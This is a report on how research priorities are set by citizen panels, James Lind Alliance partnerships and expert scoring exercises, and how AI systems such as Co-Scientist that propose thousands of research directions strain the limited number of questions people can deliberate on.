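# Setting research priorities when AI proposes more directions than people can review

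## Who sets research priorities, and what changes when AI proposes the questions

Setting research priorities means deciding which research questions deserve money, staff and laboratory time when there is not enough for all of them. Most of this happens inside science, where a scientist picks a project and applies for a grant, and a funder approves or rejects it. Since the 1980s, some organisations have tried to give other people a say, including patients, carers and citizens with no connection to research. They hold meetings and run surveys that lead to a report or a ranked list. The process is slow because people need time to read, argue and change their minds.

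AI systems have begun to propose research questions too, and they do so quickly. In this report, a candidate direction is any research question, hypothesis or line of work that a person or an AI system proposes.

### Why evidence alone cannot pick the question

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to cirrhosis. Cirrhosis kills 1.4 million people a year, according to *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay on AI in science. Suppose a health charity can pay for only one project on the disease. One team wants to look for an existing drug that stops the scarring. Another wants to find ways to relieve the itching and exhaustion of people who already have cirrhosis. A third wants to know why people at high risk so often see a doctor late.

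The charity will want evidence on how many people each problem affects, what each project costs and how likely it is to succeed. But even if everyone agreed on those figures, they could still disagree about the choice, because someone has to decide how to weigh relief for people who are ill today against lives that a drug might save in fifteen years, and whether to give extra weight to patients whom the health system has served badly. A judgment that one research question is more worth pursuing than another is called a significance judgment, and it depends on values as well as facts.

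Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, studied a narrower question about the same disease when he looked for existing drugs that might treat fibrosis. He picked two candidates based on his reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist, a Google AI system that proposes hypotheses, picked three. Google DeepMind reports that in tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of the system's three blocked fibrosis and also helped liver cells regenerate. Five drugs are too few to show whether the scientist or the system chooses better, and results in cells may not hold in patients. Laboratory tests could still identify which drugs were promising, but they could not have shown whether a year of research on drugs was a better use of the money than a year of research on itching.

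### Who makes these judgments now

Scientists and funders make most significance judgments, usually without calling them that, and not always based on what matters most to anyone. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* argues that career pressure pushes scientists towards safe projects that reliably yield papers. It cites a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in which 69% of the scientists polled, all members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, thought that the pursuit of quick results was steering research too strongly. The survey measured opinion and is more than ten years old, but it is a reason to compare AI with how priorities are actually set rather than with an ideal process.

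The philosopher Philip Kitcher described an ideal called "well-ordered science". Dale Jamieson's *Science's Social Responsibility* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002) places it between rule by whatever preferences citizens happen to hold and rule by the scientific establishment or its funders. Present practice is much closer to the second. The public and semi-public bodies described below guide only part of research, and in many fields none of it.

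The best-documented of them is the Danish consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay people questions experts about a technology and then writes a report. The Danish Board of Technology, which assessed technologies for the country's parliament and public, developed the method in 1987. The Board's own description, preserved on the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* page, describes a panel of 14 citizens. The Board invites, for example, 1,000 randomly selected adults, and from those who want to take part it picks a group as mixed as possible in age, gender, education, profession and place of residence. The panel spends two weekends studying the subject, writing the questions the conference will address and helping choose the experts.

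The conference lasts three days and is open to the public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answer the panel's questions in prepared talks. On the second morning, the panel and the audience question them further. The panel then withdraws to write, often late into the evening, looking for wording that every member can accept. On the third day, it presents its document. The experts may correct factual errors but have no influence over the attitudes the panel expresses. The document and the experts' papers then go to the members of parliament.

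Other accounts give slightly different panel sizes. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation from 2025, gives a range of 12 to 16 people, and *Consensus conference*, a guide from the British public participation charity Involve, gives 10 to 20. Britain's first national conference, on plant biotechnology in 1994, had 16 panel members. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* lists a road sweeper, an airline pilot, an A-level student and a retired engineer among them. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, describes a panel that worked through difficult and incomplete science and polarised views, although people sometimes doubt that such groups can cope with technical material. The panel included an artist, a stockbroker and a tarot reader, and its report stunned politicians, bureaucrats and the panel itself.

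Most of these conferences judged a technology and did not rank research questions, so it is fair to question whether they set research priorities. The Board credits them with starting political debate and new regulation, but its example, the Danish ban on using gene tests in hiring and insurance, governs how science is applied. At least one conference did affect research funding. After the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, the Danish parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology under a research programme.

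"Citizen panel", or "citizens' panel", is the more general name for a group of non-experts who study a public question and try to reach a common view on it, but people use the term loosely. *Consensus Conferences*, a guide from the Australian foundation newDemocracy, treats it as another name for the Danish consensus conference. Health Canada, the Canadian health ministry, defines a citizens' panel as a form of consensus process based on the European model, and counted about 30 in a dozen countries between 1987 and mid-1999, 18 of them in Denmark.

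Such a panel is useful because it records what a mixed group concluded after weeks of reading and argument, whereas a poll records what people think of a subject they may never have considered. It is a poor substitute for a poll, since ten or twenty people cannot be a statistically representative sample, as Involve points out. newDemocracy adds that once a panel has reported, advocates of policies outside its consensus have to do more to justify them.

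Health research has its own procedures for dealing directly with research questions. In a priority setting partnership (PSP), patients, carers and clinicians agree on the top ten unanswered questions about a condition or an area of care. The method comes from the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, and gives people who live with an illness the same standing as people who treat it.

Expert scoring exercises are done mostly in writing. In the best-known version, the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, experts, who need not meet, propose research ideas and then score them independently against fixed criteria. The organisers combine the scores into a ranking.

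Deliberation means deciding by exchanging reasons, with participants able to change their minds, rather than only by voting or scoring. A consensus conference consists almost entirely of deliberation. A scoring exercise can cover many more ideas because experts score them without discussing them.

Conversation takes a lot of time and money. A consensus conference needs an independent facilitator, a large venue and about seven days of each panel member's time, including the two weekends. The Danish Board lists 22 of these conferences from 1987 to 2002, each on a single topic. A body's deliberative bandwidth, meaning the number of distinct candidate directions it can discuss properly in a given time, is small.

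### What an AI system that proposes research does

Co-Scientist is a good example because Google has described in some detail how it works. It runs on Gemini, Google's large language model, and divides the work among several "agents", which are instances of the model with separate instructions and jobs. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the sequence of steps.

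A scientist types a research goal in ordinary language, along with preferences and constraints such as what the laboratory can test. The software turns this into a plan that includes criteria for judging hypotheses. One agent then generates candidate hypotheses by searching the literature, looking for assumptions that would suggest new research directions if true, and simulating debates among experts.

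A second agent criticises the candidate hypotheses like a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review without web search and discards hypotheses that look flawed or already known. It then reviews the rest more fully against published work. In its most thorough check, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and evaluates each separately.

The system then ranks the hypotheses in a tournament. It compares them in pairs, often through a simulated scientific debate, and picks a winner from each pair. It rates them with the Elo system used in chess, in which a win raises a rating, a loss lowers it, and beating a highly rated opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. The software can therefore order a long list without comparing every possible pair.

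Then another agent combines, simplifies or extends the top-ranked hypotheses, and the revised versions enter the tournament. A separate agent groups similar ideas so that near-duplicates do not fill the list. The cycle repeats until the computing budget runs out, and the scientist then receives an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses.

The scientist can intervene throughout by adding ideas, reviewing the system's proposals or changing the goal, and Gottweis and colleagues say they do not aim to automate science completely. Consistent with this, their default criteria are that a hypothesis should match the stated goal, be plausible, novel and testable, and be safe to pursue. The criteria do not cover whether the goal was worth setting, which in ordinary use the scientist has already decided before the software starts.

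As the research goal gets broader, ranking hypotheses becomes partly a choice between groups of patients. If someone asks for the most promising directions in liver disease as a whole, the tournament may match a hypothesis about scarring against one about itching. It will produce a winner even though the two hypotheses concern different patients.

Google's most striking demonstration of Co-Scientist used a narrow goal. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade trying to work out how certain mobile stretches of DNA, which help antibiotic resistance spread, get into many different species of bacteria. They had found an answer but had not published it when Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem in 2024. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first matched the team's own conclusion that the DNA enters new hosts by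 using tails from a variety of viruses that infect bacteria. Penadés emailed Google to check that the company had no access to his computer, and Google DeepMind says it did not.

This is one case, and Penadés co-wrote the 2025 paper that reports it, but it is still good evidence that such a system can rank a correct, unpublished idea first. It doesn't show whether the system can choose good questions, because the Imperial team had chosen this one years earlier. Penadés also already knew the answer, which is unusual. A scientist who didn't know it would have had five plausible explanations and an order in which to test them, and would probably have started with the first.

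### Who decides which candidates people see

In May 2026 Google announced that it would open the system to individual researchers through an experimental tool. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), says the system can explore thousands of research directions and presents the tournament as a way to find the most impactful ones. Two months later the company was asking about priorities well beyond one scientist's search for a drug. It asked how governments should respond if AI agents proposed the top hypotheses for an entire field, each with an expensive plan for testing it, and whether agents could help identify the most important datasets to fund.

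Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at the company, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians are left to understand them and "to decide what questions are worth pursuing next". That division of labour only works if those deciding can see the questions. If there are far more candidate directions than people can discuss, who decides which ones they see?

A funder might gather 4,000 candidate directions on liver disease, most of them from AI systems, and convene a panel of patients and doctors with time to discuss 40. The longlist is what remains of the 4,000 after staff merge duplicates, and the shortlist is the 40 that the panel discusses. The step that cuts the longlist to the shortlist will affect the outcome far more than any single panel vote.

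The funder's board could use open delegation. It might assign the choice of the 40 to a particular ranking system, publish the criteria, and name a person who is accountable for the result and can suspend the arrangement. Open delegation depends on an admission rule, which states which candidates go forward to human review, funding or laboratory time.

The choice might also pass to a person or system in practice without anyone in authority deciding to hand it over, which is called de facto delegation. For example, a programme officer with a deadline might open a file already sorted by the software's score and send the panel the first 40 rows. The panel then deliberates carefully and votes. The minutes record a human decision, and in a sense it was one. But if the score happened to favour hypotheses that are easy to test in a dish, the questions about itching and late diagnosis may have been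 in row 900, and no patient had the chance to argue for them.

Committee secretaries trimmed lists long before AI, and even in Denmark the Board fixed the conference topic before the citizens joined. The Danish panel did write its own questions, however. A committee member who distrusts a secretary's cut from 60 items to 40 can also read the missing 20 in an evening, but nobody can check an AI's cut that way when it leaves out 3,960 items.

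Open delegation can also be a mistake, for instance if the board adopts a ranking that no one has tested. But the board then passes a dated resolution, which patients can object to and the board can reverse. In the programme officer's case there is no such resolution, and the panel may not know that anything was missing.

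## How a priority-setting exercise runs and how many questions it can handle

The panel in the liver disease example had time to discuss 40 candidate directions. Most real panels have time for fewer. A priority setting partnership takes about 25 questions to its final meeting, and its organisers choose these from hundreds or thousands of suggestions from patients, carers and clinicians. Partnerships have been cutting longlists to shortlists by hand for nearly twenty years, and their published records show how long each step takes and at which steps questions are removed.

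### From an open survey to a top ten

The James Lind Alliance (2021) describes the procedure in version 10 of its Guidebook. A charity, hospital or university team that wants to start a partnership first answers a questionnaire about its money, its staff and the research funders it hopes to influence. If the Alliance thinks the team is ready, it assigns an adviser, who is an independent facilitator paid by the partnership.

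The adviser chairs a steering group of about 12 patients, carers and clinicians, which usually meets monthly. Researchers who do not treat patients may join the group but may not vote on priorities, and drug companies may not take part in the priority setting, because both already have other ways to influence what gets studied. The group's first big decision is scope, which affects how many questions have to be processed. A partnership on depression will attract far more questions than one on tinnitus.

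The first survey asks people to write about what matters to them, without using the phrase "research questions", so that people who know nothing about research feel able to answer. It typically stays open for two or three months. A partnership on patient safety in primary care received 443 questions this way, and one on bipolar disorder received 14,398. More responses are not always better, because the later ones may add no new themes. If a thousand people send three questions each, the staff have 3,000 lines to read. Some groups therefore limit each person to three questions, close the survey at a set number of responses, or stop the analysis once no new themes appear.

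An information specialist then turns the answers into a longlist. The specialist splits answers that contain several questions, removes those outside the scope, groups the rest by theme and writes a summary question for each cluster of similar answers. The James Lind Alliance estimated in 2021 that the specialist's work, including the evidence check that follows, takes 20 to 30 days. It raised the estimate to 25 to 30 days in a shorter guide from 2023, *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership*.

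Turning some answers into summary questions requires more interpretation than it seems to. In a partnership on mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, one bereaved carer wrote that the family doctor had visited or phoned regularly. Another praised a hospice nurse who made home visits and was always available by phone, and a patient was glad to have numbers to ring. The summary question asked whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety. None of the three had mentioned chemotherapy or hospital admissions, although the Guidebook prints only a sample of the answers behind the question. The Alliance calls this stage subjective. It asks the steering group to check the wording and publishes the original answers beside each summary question so anyone can compare them.

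The next step is an evidence check, in which a question goes forward only if no reliable, up-to-date systematic review has answered it. A systematic review uses a documented search to find all the studies on a question and summarizes them. The Alliance counts a review as up to date if it is less than three years old.

The second survey asks patients, carers and clinicians to pick the ten most important questions from the longlist, and sometimes to rank them. The Alliance suggests including at most 60 to 70 questions. If the longlist exceeds that, the steering group needs a rule for deciding which questions go into the survey. The dementia partnership removed questions based on only one or two people's answers. It then asked staff of the Alzheimer's Society helpline to review the removed questions and restore any that mattered to marginalised people, who were less likely to have filled in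 the first survey.

The final workshop brings together 12 to 30 patients, carers and clinicians, usually from 9.30am to 4pm. The Alliance recommends about 25 questions and no more than 30. Participants rank the questions at home beforehand. At the workshop, they split into three mixed groups, each with a facilitator, and explain which questions they consider most and least important. Each group agrees on an order for the questions, using cards, and the organisers combine the three orders into one. After lunch, newly mixed groups revise the combined order. All the participants then decide the top ten together, voting if they cannot agree.

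Discussing 25 questions in six and a half hours leaves less than 16 minutes per question, before subtracting registration, lunch and introductions. In a group of ten, each person gets about a minute and a half per question at best. A partnership can therefore deliberate on about 25 questions in the 12 to 18 months that the whole process typically takes.

### How steeply the numbers fall

Three recent partnerships published figures for every stage. *Research priorities for faecal incontinence in adults* (O'Connor, Rose and colleagues, 2025) describes a partnership that followed version 10 of the Guidebook. *Top 10 research priorities for sepsis research* (McPeake, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) covers the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. *Research priorities for progressive pulmonary fibrosis in the UK* (Fabbri, Russell and colleagues, 2024) covers lung scarring that worsens over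 time, and describes a partnership that held its workshop online.

| | Faecal incontinence | Sepsis | Pulmonary fibrosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answering the first survey | 512 | 718 | 638 |
| Questions or comments submitted | 991 | 950 | 2,542 |
| Summary questions in the second survey | 54 | 53 | 44 |
| People answering the second survey | 373 | 941 | 834 |
| Questions at the workshop | 26 | 25 | 15 |
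| People at the workshop | 28 | 27 | 22 |
| Final priorities | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The figure of 991 excludes 77 responses that were out of scope, while the other two partnerships counted submissions before removing any.

The pulmonary fibrosis partnership received more than twice as many submissions as either of the others but produced fewer summary questions. Patients with the same disease often worry about the same things, so extra submissions mostly repeat earlier ones. Organisers with a lot of material also have a reason to write broad questions, because the second survey is limited. One of the pulmonary fibrosis questions covers both whether new treatments could have fewer side effects and whether the way a drug enters the body affects them.

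The Alliance calls the evidence check one of the most labour-intensive stages, yet it removed only four of the 48 pulmonary fibrosis questions and none of the 54 on faecal incontinence. But nobody could have known in advance that so few would be removed, and without the check, workshop participants might spend the day on a question that researchers had already answered.

The way organisers combine rankings from the second survey can decide whether a question reaches the workshop. O'Connor and colleagues ranked the questions separately for people with experience of the condition and for professionals, then added the two ranks, so a lower total meant a higher priority. The effectiveness of pelvic floor exercises came sixth with the first group and second with the professionals, for a total of 8. The effect on people's lives of needing a public toilet often or urgently came second with the first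 group and 48th with the professionals, for a total of 50. It still went to the workshop because the steering group had decided to include each group's top ten.

Other partnerships have used similar rules. In the type 2 diabetes partnership, patients and professionals disagreed so much that the steering group refused to combine their rankings. Instead, it shortlisted every question that people living with diabetes, their carers or healthcare professionals had ranked in their top ten. This gave 23 questions, and the group added one more from the top ten of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents. A combined score, though simpler, could have hidden the disagreement.

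The sepsis figures offer some evidence of what discussion adds. If the partnership had published the ten most popular questions from its second survey, four of its final priorities would have been missing. The question about the role of treatments other than antibiotics rose from 14th in the survey to third at the workshop, and the one about the safest and most effective use of antibiotics rose from 18th to tenth. The question of how often professionals miss sepsis, and why, fell from third to outside the top ten.

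Discussion may not explain all of that movement, because the 27 workshop participants were not the same people as the 941 survey respondents. The Alliance accepts that a different group on a different day could choose a different ten. It argues that people in a workshop can learn from each other's experience, while survey respondents judge from what they already know. A question ranked 18th in the survey became a priority after the workshop. One ranked 30th might have too, but the participants did not discuss it.

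### Scoring more ideas without a discussion

Igor Rudan of the University of Edinburgh led the development of the CHNRI method in 2005 and 2006, with World Bank funding. In *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Rudan (2025) describes experts typically scoring 100 to 200 of their own research ideas, several times as many as a partnership's workshop discusses.

The organisers first decide which region and population the research should serve, when it should produce benefits and how much risk is acceptable. They also choose the criteria for comparing ideas. After the experts send in their ideas, the organisers merge duplicates before scoring begins.

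The World Health Organization (WHO) used the method to set priorities for research on traditional, complementary and integrative medicine, which includes herbal remedies and acupuncture. *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* (Ahn, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers invited 120 experts, 44 of whom submitted 160 ideas. The organisers merged some ideas and split others that were too broad, which left 157. They then sent the list to all 120 experts, and 34 returned scores.

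Those experts judged each idea on five criteria:

- whether researchers could feasibly answer the question
- whether the research would produce sound evidence that a treatment works
- whether health services could deliver, afford and sustain the result
- how far it would reduce illness and death
- whether it would help underserved people

For each criterion, an expert could give 1 (likely to meet it), 0.5 (uncertain) or 0 (unlikely), or leave a blank. An expert who left no blanks made 785 judgments.

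The calculation has two steps:

**Criterion score = sum of the scores given ÷ number of experts who gave one**

**Priority score = sum of the five criterion scores ÷ 5**

Suppose ten experts score a project on relieving itching in people with cirrhosis. On feasibility, seven give it 1, two give it 0.5 and one gives it 0, so the average is 0.80. On effectiveness, six give it 1, two give it 0.5 and two leave the score blank. Only eight experts answered, so the average is 7 divided by 8, or 0.875. If the project also gets 0.90 for deliverability, 0.35 for reducing illness and death, and 0.70 for equity, its priority score is the average of all five scores, 0.725.

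Organisers can also give some criteria more weight. If a funder counted the reduction of illness and death twice, the same project's score would fall to about 0.66, even with the same expert answers. Rudan notes that patients or members of the public could help set these weights. Ahn and colleagues weighted the five criteria equally, which is also a choice about values.

In the WHO exercise, the priority scores ranged from 0.408 to 0.903, with a median of 0.649. The effect of traditional medicine on blood sugar and diabetes ranked first. Interactions between herbal remedies and conventional drugs in older patients ranked second, with a score of 0.876. The fourth and fifth ideas, on blood fats and on metabolic syndrome, were closely related to the first. People in a workshop could have discussed whether to rank the three separately, but the scorers had no chance to.

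The ranking separates the top of the list from the bottom well but is much less reliable about neighbouring places. The tenth idea scored 0.795, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.727 to 0.858, which includes the third idea's score of 0.846. The ranking also depended on the choice of experts, as the 17 scorers from high-income countries put drug interactions first and diabetes third.

According to Rudan, rankings become very stable once 45 to 55 experts have scored, but the WHO exercise had 34. Of these, 25 had also submitted ideas, so most scorers were partly scoring their own ideas. Each person's scores made up only a small share of the total, which limits how far any one scorer could raise a favourite. This doesn't correct for a preference that the whole group shares, and the exercise had no separate group of patients whose ranking could have revealed one.

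This method covers many more ideas than a partnership does, but each idea receives only five numerical scores, with no deliberation during the scoring stage.

### What takes the time and money

The Alliance publishes no total cost for a partnership, but it will send organisers a spreadsheet of examples. Partnerships must find their own funding, which cannot come directly from a company with a commercial interest in the result. Much of the work is unpaid. On the faecal incontinence steering group, for example, only the adviser was paid.

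The Alliance estimates that the adviser needs about 10 working days and the information specialist, who sorts the answers and checks the evidence, needs 20 to 30. The coordinator, who organises the meetings, publicises the surveys and recruits people for the workshop, needs at least one or two days a week for the whole 12 to 18 months, or roughly 50 to 155 days. The information specialist's work therefore takes between about a tenth and a third of these three people's time. Its true share is lower still, because these figures leave out the partnership's leader, the steering group and the two extra advisers at the workshop. Software that did all of the information specialist's work would leave most of the total working time unchanged.

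It might not shorten the exercise much either. The sepsis partnership opened its first survey in September 2023 and held its workshop in September 2024. Its two surveys were open for a total of about seven of those twelve months. The sorting and evidence review between the surveys took only about two months, so doing that work instantly would have saved no more than that.

The pulmonary fibrosis partnership had more to gain from quicker sorting. About 11 months passed between the end of its first survey in May 2021 and the start of its second in April 2022. In that time the team coded 2,542 answers, wrote the summary questions and searched the literature, and the steering group, which met 11 times over two years, reviewed the results in three working groups. Quicker sorting could have saved several months, though the group would still have needed time to read the questions and argue about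 them.

Splitting answers into separate lines, numbering them, finding obvious duplicates, searching databases and adding up votes are clerical tasks. They are slow because there is a lot of material, and doing them faster doesn't take away anyone's say. But when writing the summary questions, a careless merger can change what a patient asked for, as the mesothelioma example shows.

Other steps are slow because organisers have to make it possible for people to take part. Clinicians have told the Alliance they need six to eight weeks' notice to find cover for their clinics. Some patients need paper forms or a phone call. The autism partnership sent participants photographs of the route to the workshop, set aside a quiet room and paid for a fourth facilitator so the groups could be smaller.

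Skipping this work can change the result. A Dutch partnership on juvenile arthritis noticed that few children under 15 had answered its first survey. It ran two focus groups with children aged 10 to 13, who produced about 90 more questions, and later asked two more groups to choose their own priorities. The children's top two priorities made the final ten. One had dropped off the list during the workshop, but participants restored it, partly because they knew the children had ranked it first.

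Even a long survey period does not guarantee a diverse group of respondents. In the faecal incontinence partnership, 81% of first-survey respondents were women and 88% were white. Of the people who gave their ethnicity in the first sepsis survey, 93.5% were white. Collecting more answers through the same channels would probably have brought in similar respondents.

An online workshop saves on travel and venues but can handle fewer questions. The Alliance advises covering about 15, because discussion is less fluid and facilitators cannot easily see when someone is struggling. It also recommends four small groups instead of three, which means paying for up to four advisers. The pulmonary fibrosis partnership discussed its 15 questions in two three-hour sessions on consecutive days.

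A CHNRI exercise avoids most of these costs because the experts never have to meet. Rudan calls it quick and cheap, but he invented the method and co-wrote the WHO paper. It is hard to tell how quick the WHO exercise was, because the paper gives conflicting dates. The abstract dates the exercise from June to December 2023, but according to the methods section, invitations went out on 30 November 2023 and scoring started about six months later, on 26 May 2024. Rudan's account of the method suggests that scoring can still be faster overall because it only has to reach experts who can answer by email.

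### Whether the priorities change research

A partnership that spends 18 months agreeing on ten questions does little for patients if nobody then studies them. In 2020, Staley, Crowe and colleagues followed up 25 partnerships in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* They interviewed 20 people, most of whom had led a partnership, and heard no reports of researchers changing plans to take up a priority or dropping a topic because it was missing from a list. Researchers tended to cite a top ten to support a study they already wanted to do.

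This is weak evidence about researchers in general, because only three interviewees were researchers who had worked with a list without taking part in the partnership. The two interviewers also had long experience of supporting partnerships, which makes it less likely that they were looking for bad news. They knew of no formal audit of how many priorities had received funding, although more than 100 partnerships had used the method by then.

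Some priorities did lead to research. The partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss counted nine funded projects, including fellowships, systematic reviews and a feasibility study. Parkinson's UK joined the end-of-life charity Marie Curie and other charities to fund work on incontinence, which had appeared in several top tens. Charities that fund research could build the priorities into their plans, but none in the study had decided to fund only the top ten. By contrast, seven years after the partnership on Lyme disease, no British study had addressed any of its priorities. Doctors and patients disagree about the chronic form of the disease, and the patient organisation had been unable to recruit any clinical researchers to the steering group.

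Part of the trouble is that a top ten consists of broad topics that someone still has to turn into studies. One funder did this without talking to the partnership and wrote such a poor call for proposals that nobody could design a project to fit it, so the question went unfunded. Funders also misread a question about how parenting styles affect young people's mental health treatment as one about parents with mental illness. By this stage, some steering groups were exhausted and had run out of money. The person who led both the cellulitis and eczema partnerships found it hard to keep up momentum on cellulitis because no charity existed for it, whereas the Eczema Society supported the eczema partnership.

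Research ideas that experts rank highly do not all appeal equally to funders. In 2009 the WHO showed funders the top ten priorities from CHNRI exercises on each of five major causes of child death. Sixteen funding agency representatives ranked them by how likely their agencies were to pay for them and divided an imaginary $100 among the most fundable. The average amounts ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, about an eightfold difference among ideas that had all reached a top ten. Rudan reports that funders' views often differed from those of researchers.

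One list has fared much better. In 2015 a network of children's emergency researchers in Britain and Ireland published its priorities, and studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of them, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. But the network chose those priorities by surveying its own members, without patients or families, and the same members then did research on them. They may have been planning some of those studies anyway.

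## Working out whether AI proposals exceed what people can review

Anyone running a priority-setting exercise can check for overload with two numbers. L is the number of distinct candidate directions that arrive in one cycle, once staff have merged the duplicates. C is the number that people can discuss in that cycle, in other words the body's deliberative bandwidth. If L is larger than C, then:

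**Share never discussed = 1 − C ÷ L**

Partnerships already leave many questions out of their workshops. The faecal incontinence partnership put 54 questions in its second survey and discussed 26 at its workshop, leaving out 52%. The share was 53% for sepsis and 66% for pulmonary fibrosis. But hundreds of patients and clinicians had seen the omitted questions in the survey and could have voted for them. If all 4,000 candidates in the liver disease example were distinct, a panel that discussed 40 would leave out 99%, and those would be far too many to put in a survey.

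L has to be the number of candidates before any software cuts the list. Co-Scientist gave José Penadés only five explanations, few enough for anyone to read, but those five remained after it had reviewed and ranked a longer list. A funder that counts only the proposals scientists submit after such a cut may find no overload, however many candidates the software discarded.

### What 1,000 or 10,000 candidates would cost in people's time

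A workshop that divides six hours of discussion equally among 26 questions can spend about 14 minutes on each. At that pace, 1,000 questions would take about 38 such days. A group meeting one day a week would need almost nine months, and by the end few members would remember the first questions well enough to compare them with the last. Fitting all 1,000 into one day would leave about 22 seconds for each.

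Organisers could cut the time needed from 38 days to 13 by giving each of the three small groups a different third of the list. But they would no longer have three independent rankings to compare, and each question's place would depend on the ten or so people who happened to discuss it.

The World Health Organization asked each expert in its exercise on traditional medicine to score 157 ideas on five criteria, which required 785 judgments. Assuming ten seconds per judgment, that takes about 2.2 hours. Scoring 10,000 ideas at that rate would take about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks. If the organisers split the ideas so that ten of the 34 experts scored each one, each expert would need about 41 hours.

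| Distinct candidates | Share never discussed at one workshop | Workshop days to discuss them all | Hours per expert if all 34 score every idea | Hours per expert if ten score each idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 97.4% | 38 | 14 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 385 | 139 | 41 |

The ten seconds per judgment is an assumption, and it is probably too short for AI proposals, which can include a proposed mechanism and a plan for testing it. At 30 seconds per judgment, the total review time rises from 41 hours to about 123.

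Splitting the work also makes the scores less precise. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of scorers, so cutting the scorers from 34 to ten makes a confidence interval about 1.8 times as wide. For the tenth-ranked idea in the WHO exercise, the interval would widen from about 0.13 to roughly 0.24, which is about half the gap between the best and worst scores. Reviewers could use such rough scores to remove the weakest ideas, but not to reliably pick the best ten out of 10,000. Some experts also score more generously than others, so an idea's rank would depend partly on who scored it.

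Volunteers may refuse to give a full week. If each of the 34 experts gave only the original 2.2 hours, and each idea still needed ten scorers, the group could score about 530 ideas. That is 20 times as many as a workshop discusses, but it would leave 95% of a list of 10,000 unscored by any human.

### How many candidates are arriving

Grant application counts come closest to measuring how many proposals reach an organization that must choose among them. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports on a Research on Research Institute analysis of 12 funders, which found that applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 2025. Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which support early-career researchers, rose by 142%. If applications to a funder grew by 57% and it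 made the same number of awards, a 20% success rate would fall below 13%.

The applications also got better. In 2025, 5% fell short of the quality threshold for further consideration, compared with 20% in 2018. Reviewers can reject poor applications quickly, so the ones that pass the threshold take most of the work. A funder that received 100 applications and rejected 20% at the threshold would have 80 left to compare. With 157 applications and a 5% rejection rate, it would have 149. The example mixes two starting years, 2018 and 2022, but it shows how the number of applications left to compare can grow faster than the number received.

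Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who presented the analysis in *Nature*, say nobody can yet tell whether or how AI use caused these changes. A shortage of academic jobs could also increase fellowship applications. The timing and the rise in quality make AI a likely contributor, but the 57% figure covers all applications, so it does not show how many were AI-generated.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted scientists who use AI more often than average.

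Those percentages do not give a value for L, because a scientist whose backlog grew from ten ideas to 12 counts the same as one whose backlog grew from ten to 1,000. The study also did not assess whether the waiting hypotheses were any good. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led it, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that he suspects many are worth considering. That seems plausible, since scientists presumably drop the ideas they think are hopeless.

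A funder would struggle to count AI-generated proposals because many arrive under a scientist's name. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring possible directions, these scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a summary of the same research, reports that 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. People who join such a plan are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so the share among all scientists may be lower. Still, a funder that counted only proposals labelled as AI work would miss most of this AI use.

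The most striking figures come from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. The manuscripts answer existing problems, so they provide little evidence of how many new directions an AI system would propose, but they show how much material one company can hand to reviewers in a day.

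None of these figures measures how many AI-generated candidates reach a citizen panel or a priority setting partnership. A partnership collects its questions through surveys, so it would receive large numbers of AI-generated ones only if people pasted in AI-written answers or the organisers invited AI proposals. A funder with an open call is more exposed. The evidence of pressure is therefore much stronger for funders than for patient bodies, where overload has so far only been projected from what a workshop can handle.

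### How many of the candidates are different

A set of 10,000 hypotheses from an AI system may contain far fewer distinct ideas. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a study by Pal and colleagues of a system that builds a network of connected scientific concepts. They ran it for up to 2,000 iterations. After a few hundred, new concepts no longer took the network farther from its starting point. But the number of distinct concepts kept growing, and the system kept finding new connections between distant concepts.

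This is only partly reassuring for reviewers. A new connection between two familiar concepts can be a good new hypothesis, so the study does not show that most late candidates are variants of early ones. It does suggest that running the same system for longer is a poor way to find unfamiliar concepts. DeBardeleben concludes that eventually a new starting point or a real experiment may be worth more than another iteration.

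Scientists who use AI may also converge on similar proposals. In Codreanu's survey, about half the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas. If many applicants ask similar systems for a safe project on the same disease, a funder can expect some answers to overlap.

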